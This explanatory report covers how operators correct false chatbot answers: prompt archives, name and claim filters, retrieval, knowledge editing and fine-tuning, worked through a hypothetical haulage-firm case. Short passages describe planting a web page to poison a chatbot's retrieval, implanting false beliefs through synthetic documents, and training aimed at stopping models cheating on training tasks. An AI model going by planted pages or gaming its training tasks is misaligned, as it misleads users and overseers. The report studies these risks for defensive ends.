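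A dated archive lets outsiders compare versions line by line. Willison (2026) used Claude Code to turn Anthropic's page into a change history with publication dates, and found that the lines about Trump had been removed. With a similar archive for America.gov, reporters could have checked within minutes whether the government had announced a new rule on political questions.

Such an archive is incomplete. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. It also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools. Filters and routing rules can change an answer while the published prompt stays the same. Old code can also contain instructions. According to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, xAI blamed a later Grok meltdown on outdated code with instructions to be "maximally based", slang for holding strong opinions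 even if they are troubling. Outsiders also have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

The archive has other gaps as a record of correction times. Anthropic dates its versions by the day, which is too coarse for a change that takes an hour, and it doesn't state when it learned of the error that prompted a new line. Adding the hour and a short reason to each entry would take little work and would make unannounced removals easier to spot.

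Publishing a correction can also hurt the person it is meant to help. A public line stating that Tom Osei has no fraud conviction would put his name next to the allegation. For private individuals, an operator could publish the time and type of the change but withhold the name.

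## Blocking or rewriting the false answer

A line in the system prompt makes the right answer more likely but can't guarantee it. If the chatbot still attributes Marsh Lane Foods' fine to Marsh Lane Freight after staff add such a line, the operator can add a filter that blocks or rewrites the false answer before the user reads it. Like the line in the prompt, the filter is only a mitigation.

The table lists the main types from least to most precise. Operators seldom publish their own figures, so the times are rough estimates for an operator that already runs such filters.

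| Filter | Time to deploy | Delay added to each answer | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the AI answer for certain queries | Minutes to hours | Practically none | Ordinary search results, or a notice |
| Blocking a name or phrase | Minutes to hours | Practically none | An error message, sometimes in mid-answer |
| Classifier that recognises the claim | Hours to days | A fraction of a second, or longer if it needs the whole draft | A refusal or a prepared text |
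| Second model that checks and rewrites the draft | Days to weeks | Probably seconds | A changed answer, usually without notice |

### Switching off the AI answer

A search engine can drop its AI-written answer and still show the usual links, so it can use a simple filter that skips the AI answer when a query matches an entry on a list.

Google appears to have done something like this in January 2026, after The Guardian reported that its AI Overviews gave misleading health information. For the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the overview listed numbers without allowing for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The British Liver Trust (2026) warned that someone seriously ill could think their result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that by Sunday 11 January Google had removed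 the overview for this query and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". On Tuesday 13 January, both searches showed short excerpts from ordinary results instead.

Reworded searches still produced overviews at first. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* gives "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" as examples (LFT stands for liver function test) and says Google was reviewing them. Google may have acted on these quickly. TechCrunch tried several of the queries hours after The Guardian reported the removals and saw no overviews, although Google still offered to answer in its separate AI Mode, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns*. But Becker's doesn't say whether these included the reworded queries. A day later, Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews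 results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) still described the removal as limited to specific phrases.

Google did not concede that the overviews were false. Its spokesperson told The Independent that the company's clinicians had found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances, and that Google also works on overviews that miss context. The two sides may mostly agree on the facts, since a range can be accurate for some patients and misleading for others.

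How long the correction took depends on when Google first heard of the problem. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, is dated 2 January. Counting from then, Google took at most nine days. But the British Liver Trust noticed the error in early 2025, and that May 70 health organisations contributed to a report on Google's AI search results. The charity doesn't say when it told Google. If the report reached Google in May, the correction took about eight months. Either way, the correction is confirmed for only two phrases.

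Google could instead have switched off overviews for every query about liver tests. This would have caught the rewordings but also removed any accurate overviews on the subject. The charities asked Google to give priority to verified UK sources and direct people to NHS-approved advice. In November 2026 the same charity, under its new name Liver UK (2026), signed an open letter asking the UK government for safety standards. Its communications director said there were still "no consistent safeguards" to ensure that AI health answers come from reliable sources.

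### Blocking a name

A chatbot usually has no list of links to show instead, so a block leaves the user with nothing unless the operator writes a replacement. In late November 2024, users noticed that when ChatGPT had to write "David Mayer", it stopped, displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that this happened wherever the name appeared in a prompt, and even when a user spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. That last prompt did not contain the name itself, so the filter was probably searching the model's output.

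Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names worked normally in the API, which suggests that OpenAI had added the block to the ChatGPT product without changing the model.

Only the block on Hood has a reasonably clear origin. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed ChatGPT breaking on Hood's name about a month after the threat. OpenAI had mitigated the problem quickly, but the block was still in place in December 2024, a year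 and a half later, with no sign of reversion.

Ars Technica infers that the other names were also on the list because of complaints about false statements. This explanation fits Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal, but it fits Zittrain poorly, since he had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT could still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt is right that most of this is speculation. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

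OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. A Reddit user had raised the problem on 26 November, and Techdirt found the name working again on Monday 2 December, so the mistaken block lasted at least about six days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* confirmed the next day that the name worked, while the other five names still failed.

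Blocking a name affected everyone who shared it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. A David Mayer who wanted help with his own CV would have met the same error. For the freight company, a block on "Marsh Lane" would prevent answers about both firms and every street of that name. Blocking only "Marsh Lane Freight" would be narrower, but the chatbot could then no longer tell a customer how to contact the firm.

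A name block is attractive after a legal threat like Hood's, or an injunction such as the Munich one discussed under legal deadlines, because it is quick to apply and easy to check. Techdirt argues that it may also be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance claims, but that it can't scale. Each new name on the list denies the service to more people who never complained.

### Recognising the claim

A name block matches words regardless of what the sentence means. An operator can instead use a classifier, a model that checks whether a draft makes a particular claim. To train one to detect the false claim about the fine, staff would collect answers that say the freight company was fined, along with correct answers about both firms. The correct answers should include explicit corrections, such as "The court fined Marsh Lane Foods, not Marsh Lane Freight", because these use nearly the same words as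 the falsehood and a poor classifier would block them too.

Staff can have a first version of the filter within hours if they instruct a general-purpose model to judge answers. Training and testing a small, fast classifier is more likely to take days. The check itself is quick, but chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that needs the complete draft makes the user wait for the model to finish. An operator can check sentence by sentence instead, but then the filter may cut off an answer that the user has already begun to read.

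Even an accurate classifier flags mostly good answers when the falsehood is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 contain the false claim, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 95 bad answers and about 1,000 good ones, so only 8.7% of its flags are right.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of answers that contain the falsehood, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

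$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

In the example, good answers account for more than ten times as many flags as false ones. Catching all 100 false answers instead of 95 would raise the share of correct flags to only 9.1%. To raise it much further, staff would have to flag fewer good answers.

They can do this by narrowing the topic first. Suppose a simple search for "Marsh Lane" picks out 2,000 of the million answers, including all 100 false ones, and the classifier examines only those. If it still wrongly flags 0.1% of the good answers, it will block about 2 of them instead of 1,000, and 98% of its flags will be right.

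That is probably too optimistic, because a true statement about Marsh Lane Foods' fine looks much more like the falsehood than a pasta recipe does. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the good answers on this topic, it will stop 95 of them, and only half its flags will be right. That is still less than a tenth of the good answers lost without narrowing, but all 95 are about one of the two Marsh Lane firms, so the harm falls on the people most likely to want accurate information about them. The name search can also miss false answers. If 10 of the 100 refer to the firm only as "the company", they won't reach the classifier, and it will stop about 86 false answers instead of 95.

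### Checking and rewriting the draft

Wrong flags do less damage if the operator checks flagged drafts again instead of blocking them. The operator can pass the draft to another model, which corrects it before the user sees it.

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from IBM. The system splits an answer into single claims and searches the web for pages relevant to each. A model judges whether each page supports or contradicts each claim, and the system combines these judgements into a probability that the claim is true. It labels a claim false if the probability is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5, for example because there is no evidence either way. A model then rewrites the answer using the false and unverified claims and the evidence against them. The system keeps the new version if it scores better, and can repeat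 the process.

This takes a lot of computing. With 5 claims and 8 pages, the system has to judge 40 claim-page pairs and then check the rewritten answer as well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues count model calls rather than seconds. Many of the calls can run at the same time, but the search, comparison and rewriting have to happen in sequence, so users would probably notice the delay. The researchers also trained a smaller model to rewrite an answer in a single call. On their main test set, its average relative gain in precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports) was a little under 60% of the full system's.

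On 200 answers from that test set, which mixes human answers with deliberately false ones, precision rose from 71% to 92% on average across four models. But the same checker guided the rewriting and scored the results, which probably inflated the improvement. People who checked the corrections to 30 answers found that the system had fixed 67.4% of the false claims but preserved only 60.9% of the true ones. The answers contained 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims on average, so rewriting fixed about 1.6 false claims per answer and lost about 1.7 true ones.

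The system also changed statements that needed no correction. In a test on 100 true claims, another model judged the output equivalent to the original in 60 to 87% of cases, depending on which model did the rewriting. This test was unusually hard because the data set pairs every claim with both supporting and conflicting documents. On answers to history questions, where precision was typically already above 89%, the system gained little or nothing, and the rival methods often made the answers worse. The rewriting models included Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, which newer models have overtaken, so current systems may do less damage.

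An operator would therefore gain little from rewriting every answer, because most don't contain the falsehood. It could send only flagged drafts to the second model, or 1,095 answers instead of a million in the first example. If a flag is wrong, the second model should return the draft unchanged, and the user only waits a little longer.

Correcting a known falsehood is also easier than the task IBM set its system, which has to find errors that nobody has reported. Staff already know the false claim and the true one, so the second model needs no web search and often has to change only one sentence. The models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested repaired the largest number of planted errors when told how to fix them. Staff should also tell the model to leave the other sentences alone, and compare each draft with its rewrite to check that it did.

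### Silence and correction

Blocking an answer stops the falsehood but doesn't correct it. After OpenAI blocked Brian Hood's name, ChatGPT could no longer call him a criminal, but it also couldn't identify him as the whistleblower. Someone who had read the false version and came back to check it would have found only an error message. As with America.gov's refusals, the error rate doesn't measure this loss.

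Whether a block leads to recovery depends on what an acceptable answer would be. If the chatbot has invented a fraud conviction for Tom Osei, a prepared reply that it has no reliable information about any conviction may be the best answer available. The filter should show that reply only to people who asked about his record. The mistaken fine has a right answer, so recovery requires the chatbot to attribute the fine to Marsh Lane Foods. Google's removals fall between these two cases. People who searched for liver test ranges no longer saw the misleading summary but still had links to read, and Becker's notes that in some cases the top result was The Guardian's article about the removals.

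Blocking an answer without explanation can also start rumours. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on Reddit's conspiracy forum, where many users suspected a connection to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. Ars Technica found no evidence of one. With little effort, OpenAI could have told users that a filter had stopped the answer and given them a link for reporting mistakes, which might have helped staff find the wrongly blocked name sooner.

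## Correcting through search and retrieved documents

With retrieval, the operator can put the right answer in the model's context before it writes, whereas a filter acts on a false answer after the model has written it. For Marsh Lane Freight, having the model always search and excluding the old trade directory that lists Ann Reeve would remove most of the wrong answers without changing the weights.

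### Three routes

An operator can get the source page corrected, add the right answer to its own document store, or make the system run a search whenever it gets a certain kind of question.

Correcting the page means asking the directory's publisher to remove Reeve's name. This is the only route that also helps other companies' chatbots, but its timing is the hardest to predict. After the publisher acts, a crawler (a program that copies web pages for a search index) has to visit the page again, and the index has to replace its old copy. If the crawler visits every $T$ days and the correction falls at random between two visits, the wait averages $T/2$ days and can reach $T$. For a page visited every 30 days, that is 15 days on average and 30 at worst. Crawlers generally visit busy news sites far more often than quiet directories. Site owners can usually ask a search engine for an early visit,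 but Osei doesn't own the directory. Stored copies of pages or answers in the chatbot's own system can add more delay.

Direct evidence on this delay is scarce, though the fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a before-and-after trial, described later under documented cases. While waiting for the crawler, the operator can exclude the directory from its search results and readmit it once the index holds the corrected page.

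A document store is quicker to correct, since adding an entry can take minutes. Staff write a short, dated document about the handover, and the system retrieves it when someone asks about the firm's leadership. The operator controls the wording, but the entry reaches only products that use the store, and somebody has to update it when Osei leaves.

Forcing a search requires a rule such as "always search when a question asks who holds a post". Like a search rule in the system prompt, this rule covers every firm at once but does nothing about bad pages such as the directory.

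### No search, or the wrong page

In all three routes, the system has to search, find the right page, use it and read it correctly. If the chances of passing these steps were 90%, 80%, 95% and 97%, only 66% of answers would include the correction.

ChatGPT's early denials of Maduro's capture failed at the first step, deciding to search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how often other models fail there. They gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news that appeared after the models' training and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, but got 38 of 39 right when it did. Its comparison with GPT-5 mini is not quite fair, because Mistral Small was told to search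 only for current information or obscure facts, and a flaw in the test software kept that instruction from GPT-5 mini. The search records for the Gemini and Claude models were too unreliable to interpret.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also scored higher on news questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent" (0.83 to 0.85), than on those that didn't (0.57 to 0.58). The score is the share of questions on which the model searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it neither searched nor had a sound answer. "Who runs Marsh Lane Freight?" has no time cue. Users will often leave out words like "now", so a rule that forces a search should depend on the kind of fact the question asks for.

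*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), since updated with tests from August 2026, has the closest match to Osei's complaint. It includes 288 questions about offices, leadership positions and similar facts that changed after the models' training. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each allowed two searches, got 61 to 71% right. When given results from a separate Google Search pipeline, the same models got 85 to 91% right, so the answers were on the web and the models could mostly use them. The built-in search failed mainly because of poor queries and poor choice of sources. Newer models do better than all four, but the gap shows that a system can search and still not find the correction.

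### The Stanford audit

The most detailed evidence on where correction through search fails comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 multiple-choice questions from the articles of each of six regional BBC News services. Each question had five options and was about a detail in that day's news. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search on, which gave 12,600 answers.

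Overall, 88.1% of the answers were right. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini at 69.0%. Search tools can evidently pick up new, widely reported facts within about a day, but these results give little indication of how soon they pick up an edit to an old directory page.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories by majority vote. The table groups four of the smaller categories together.

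| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: nothing relevant found, or too little | 38.8% |
| Source divergence: a page on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| Inference override: the model's own reasoning or beliefs displaced the evidence | 8.2% |
| Misreading, or mixing up names, dates or qualifiers | 11.1% |
| Badly formatted answer | 9.2% |

All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the first two categories make up more than 70%, and however errors are split between them, supplying the right page is usually harder for an operator than getting the model to read it. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since inference override caused 21.2% of its errors.

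Source divergence is especially dangerous for corrections because the answer looks well supported. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but a model answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12%. The directory that lists Reeve misleads the chatbot in much the same way.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9 to 91.3% for the other five services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that without GPT-4o mini the error rate was still about 16% in Hindi and 5 to 8% elsewhere. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches tended to return English pages. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions.

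Suzgun and colleagues did not test corrections, but their results suggest that a correction published only in Hindi could fail to reach even people who ask in Hindi, because chatbots could still take the falsehood from an uncorrected English page. For the same reason, an English correction may help readers of other languages. If a falsehood appears in several languages, the operator should have the English sources corrected as well as the local ones, then test each language separately. Part of the Hindi gap may come from the study itself. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results, and BBC Hindi carried more of the local stories that chatbots handle badly everywhere. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish came within about two percentage points of English, so the problem doesn't affect every other language.

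The researchers also changed one detail in questions about US and Canadian news to give them a false premise. Four chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and its score was barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. The test covered only four days of English-language news, with 100 questions per model, and the researchers regard it more as a probe of weaknesses than as an estimate of everyday performance. But falsehoods do spread through such questions. For example, someone who read last week's wrong answer may ask, "How long has Ann Reeve run Marsh Lane Freight?" Staff should include questions like this when they measure the error rate.

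The reported accuracy figures are probably too high for ordinary use. When the researchers removed the answer options on one day, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. BBC News is also prominent on the web, whereas a haulage firm's announcement may appear on only one page that nobody links to. However, the BBC blocks some AI companies' crawlers, which may have lowered accuracy because the chatbots of companies that complied had to find its facts elsewhere.

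### When the page and the weights disagree

A model that finds the firm's page may still answer with Reeve's name from its weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether models answer from the prompt or from their weights, using 450 facts, mostly about films and other creative works. Each question followed one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

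The models were less likely to switch to the false answer if they had answered from memory earlier in the conversation. Claude then switched 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Both switched in about 95% of cases for the least-known third of the facts, but only 71 to 72% for the best-known third. The higher rate for little-known facts is encouraging for Osei, because few people have written about his firm. The effect of earlier answers is another reason to test corrections late in a conversation.

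Instructions had a larger effect than fame. When told to use only the document, the models all did. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document only 6 to 12% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran similar tests on 31 open models of at most 32 billion parameters, probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models tended to rely on memory more often. Replacing a bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. For one model, rewording the question changed how often it relied on memory by 95 points. An entry in the operator's store should therefore explain the handover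 in a short paragraph instead of giving just Osei's name, and staff should test it with many wordings.

Researchers disagree about which facts resist correction. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a 2025 keynote, reports that retrieved text persuades models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. In those experiments, these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity mattered, while the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. Both results may hold, since Jeripity Venkata's sample consisted mostly of stable facts. The leadership of Marsh Lane Freight is obscure but has just changed, so the two findings suggest opposite outcomes, and only a direct test would show which is right in this case.

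These experiments also differ from real corrections because the text was false. A model has no direct way to check which claim is true, but a true one may fit better with the rest of its training data. A real search also returns several pages, which may conflict. According to earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews, models given conflicting passages tend to favor the one that matches what they learned in training. That would explain why the directory did so much damage in the Marsh Lane tests, and why removing it may help more than adding a second correct page.

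### Storing corrections beside the model

Ordinary retrieval searches for documents that might help answer a question. Some knowledge-editing methods use retrieval more narrowly. They store a list of corrections and retrieve one only when a question matches it, without changing the model's weights.

An early example is SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built from a list of edits and two small models. One of these, the scope classifier, estimates the probability $g(z,x)$ that a question $x$ falls within the scope of a stored correction $z$. The system picks the correction $z^*$ with the highest probability and then applies a simple rule:

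$$\text{answer}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{main model's answer to } x & \text{if } g(z^*,x)<0.5\\ \text{second small model's answer to } x \text{ given } z^* & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

With ten corrections stored, SERAC answered 98.6% of simple questions about the corrected facts as intended, and 91.3% on a harder set that included questions whose answers followed from a correction. Its weak point was the classifier that matches inputs to stored corrections. On fact-checking claims that resembled a correction but lay outside its scope, the classifier was right only 70.6% of the time. For the freight firm, that kind of mistake would mean answering a question about Marsh Lane Foods with Osei's name.

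In-context editing does not need a second answering model. The best-known version, IKE (Zheng et al., 2023), puts the correction into the main model's prompt along with worked examples. Some examples restate the new fact, some answer a rephrased question, and some show a neighbouring fact that should stay the same. In the Osei case, a neighbouring fact might be that the court fined Marsh Lane Foods.

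A prompt has limited room for examples, and each one can weaken the influence of the others. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose the examples, with penalties for disturbing neighbouring facts. On a small Llama model, the correction succeeded 91.1% of the time, but the model kept only 63.4% of neighbouring facts, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier method of this type. Disturbing more than a third of neighbouring facts would still be hard to defend in a public product.

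LightEdit, introduced in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), does much better on this point by matching questions to corrections in two steps. A fast search first picks the five stored corrections closest to the question. A small language model, the selector, then compares each one with the question and discards those it classifies as irrelevant. If none remain, the original model answers without any correction.

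If a correction does remain, LightEdit adds it to the prompt and also weakens the old answer. It adjusts the score of each candidate $t$ for the first token:

$$\log p'(t)=\log p(t\mid \text{correction, question})-0.2\,\log p(t\mid \text{fact's subject and relation alone})$$

Suppose the model gives "Reeve" a probability of 0.90 and "Osei" 0.01 without the correction. With the correction in its context, "Reeve" is still more likely, at 0.50 to 0.45. The adjusted scores are about −0.67 for Reeve and 0.12 for Osei, so the answer now begins with "Osei". To make this adjustment, the operator needs access to the model's token probabilities, which a business using someone else's model may not have.

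Jung and colleagues stored 1,000 corrections for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated it on three test sets. The model gave the corrected answer to 95 to almost 100% of direct questions and 81 to 96% of questions that tested generalisation. It left 98 to 99.8% of unrelated answers unchanged. With 5,000 corrections on one of the sets, the average score barely changed. The selector contributed much to these results, since without it only 46% of unrelated answers on that set stayed the same.

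The selector's decisions were right 83 to 100% of the time, depending on the test set. On a broader benchmark that it had not trained on, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged fell to 92.4%. Even a change rate of 0.3%, close to LightEdit's best, would alter about 3,000 unrelated answers in a million. An operator could avoid most of these changes by consulting the store only when a question mentions "Marsh Lane", as with a filter. Larger models may be better at ignoring an irrelevant correction, but none of these studies tested the methods on a model as large as those in public chatbots.

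### What retrieval costs

A model that accepts a correction from one short text will probably also accept a lie from one. Jeripity Venkata's results imply that a rival firm could plant a page about Osei's supposed fraud conviction and get a chatbot to repeat the claim, provided the search found that page and nothing better. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but notes that nobody has tested such prompts against attackers. For an outdated fact, the instruction could also backfire by making the model answer "Ann Reeve" again, since that is the name in its weights. It would be safer to mark entries in the operator's own store as verified and to require a second independent source before repeating a serious claim from the open web.

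Forced searches can also make a chatbot less likely to admit that it doesn't know something. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improves accuracy on questions that have answers but makes models worse at declining those that don't. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, in long conversations and when search results were noisy. Models got much better at declining when the results included text that directly indicated there was no answer. For an invented criminal conviction, a stored note that staff looked for a source and found none may therefore work better than another web search.

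Every search takes time and computing power. In the Marsh Lane example, the router already searches on 60% of the questions, so always searching would mean two thirds more searches for that class of question. Looking up a stored correction takes less of both. LightEdit took 0.20 seconds per answer, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for versions of the same model with edited weights, and saving a new correction took practically no time. SERAC's more careful classifier raised the time per check from 7 to 19 milliseconds on a very small model.

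The old error also remains in the weights. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Users who turn search off, and businesses that use the API without it, would again get the wrong name, Ann Reeve. The operator could also apply its store of corrections to those requests, but it would have to keep the entry for as long as the model stays in use. Retrieval can achieve recovery within hours, but reversion requires a model that gives the right name without retrieval.

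## Changing the model itself by fine-tuning or editing

The operator needs a model that has learned about Tom Osei before it can safely remove the prompt line and the store entry about Marsh Lane Freight. It can fine-tune the current model on examples that contain the right answer, or use knowledge editing, which calculates a small change to the weights without a long training run. Businesses that use the model through the API also get either change once they move to the new version.

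### Writing the training examples

Repeatedly training a model on the obvious example, "Tom Osei runs Marsh Lane Freight", can teach it to finish that sentence without teaching it to answer users' questions about who signs the firm's contracts or which company Osei works for.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which surrounds a fact with thousands of varied texts. For the freight firm it would work like this:

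1. Staff write several paragraphs about the handover, its date and the reason older sources name Reeve.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the handover, such as trade news or a supplier's newsletter, and suggests ideas for each type.
3. The model writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
4. Staff put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
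5. They train the chatbot's model on the mixture.

A model trained without the marker and the web pages tended to bring up the new fact when users asked about something else. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, the fact carried over less well to new contexts.

They used 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages for each fact, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, or 20 million tokens in total. Smaller sets can work. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used 10,000 documents per fact on a model with eight billion parameters.

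A real correction needs more care than these experiments did, because the documents contain invented details. A made-up interview with Osei might give him a home town and a previous employer, and the model could learn those as well. Staff would have to limit the documents to details they had verified. An invented fraud conviction is harder to correct, because thousands of documents denying it would associate Osei's name with the word "fraud". Training the model to say that it has no reliable information is probably safer.

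### What else the training changes

Teaching a model new facts can damage its recall of old ones. In an experiment from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on known facts left out of the training set peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the new facts. When the researchers removed the new facts from the training set, accuracy stayed level, so the new facts caused the loss.

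*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning, and that their tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as they learn these facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found the same problem in long answers and in single claims. If the rise is also linear for small numbers of new facts, one correction would increase hallucination very little, and several thousand would increase it a lot.

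The new answer can also turn up where it doesn't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned names become more likely even in irrelevant contexts, so the chatbot might start to name Osei as the head of other haulage firms. Near the end of training, the paper's remedy, KnownPatch, adds a small number of facts that the model had already learned. Copying this would take an operator little work.

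These results suggest that some falsehoods are safer to fine-tune away than others. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Training a model to recall such a fact adds nothing new, and in the 2026 experiment such training did no measurable harm. But Osei took over last month, so his appointment is new to any model whose training ended before then.

Operators can also try to further train a different version of the model on plain documents, then transfer what it learns to the chat model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies this method, called grafting. Researchers are pursuing it partly because training a finished chat model directly on a narrow set of texts can damage it.

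Ordinary benchmarks can miss such damage. Sutradhar and Roger gave their fine-tuned models three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the scores stayed within noise of the original model's. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including "the Ondari River", which they had made up. The models trained on a single false fact had become worse at telling real things from invented ones. This side effect is serious for a chatbot that already invents claims about obscure firms.

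### How firmly the model holds the new fact

A good correction should hold even when a user insists that Reeve still runs the firm. Slocum and colleagues measured this firmness, which they call belief depth, by checking whether a model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact under challenge, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in the 70-billion-parameter model. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. They compared synthetic documents with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, an editing method explained below.

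The model with the system prompt used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them over four turns. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the others unchanged. The models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the false facts, even after the researchers told them, "You were just finetuned on something false." In a separate test on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of extra thinking made almost no difference. Models gave up the false gravity law and similar facts more easily.

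The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes single statements. Slocum and colleagues had to break each multi-paragraph story into separate sentences to use it. A single statement such as "Tom Osei runs Marsh Lane Freight" would suit it better.

All these facts were false. A true correction should be easier to implant because it fits with everything else the model reads, and the handover resembles the plausible news events for which the method worked best. But the implanted beliefs are also firm, which makes a mistaken correction dangerous. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended the false facts with details from their invented documents. If Reeve won in court and took the firm back, a chatbot trained this way might tell her lawyer that he was wrong.

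*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on training tasks as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop such cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour, and it failed. A fact about a haulage firm is much simpler than that attitude, but the result is a reason to test whether a model uses a correction as well as whether it can state it.

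Sutradhar and Roger tried a method that falls between fine-tuning and prompting. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new fact in the tag and measured how often the model used it as its own knowledge without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. With such a model, an operator could correct new falsehoods by putting text in the tag, without further training. Under pressure, the model abandoned the inserted fact more easily than a model trained on that fact alone. It did worst on events after its cutoff, partly because it kept citing the prompt. Citing the prompt is hardly a fault in a correction, since a user loses nothing by reading "according to information I was given".

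### Why the correction waits for the next version

Training is only part of the work. Suppose staff need three days to write and check the documents, one day to train the model, seven days to run regression tests (which compare the old and new models on subjects that should not have changed) and ten days to release the new model in stages. The correction then takes 21 days, and doubling the training speed would save half a day.

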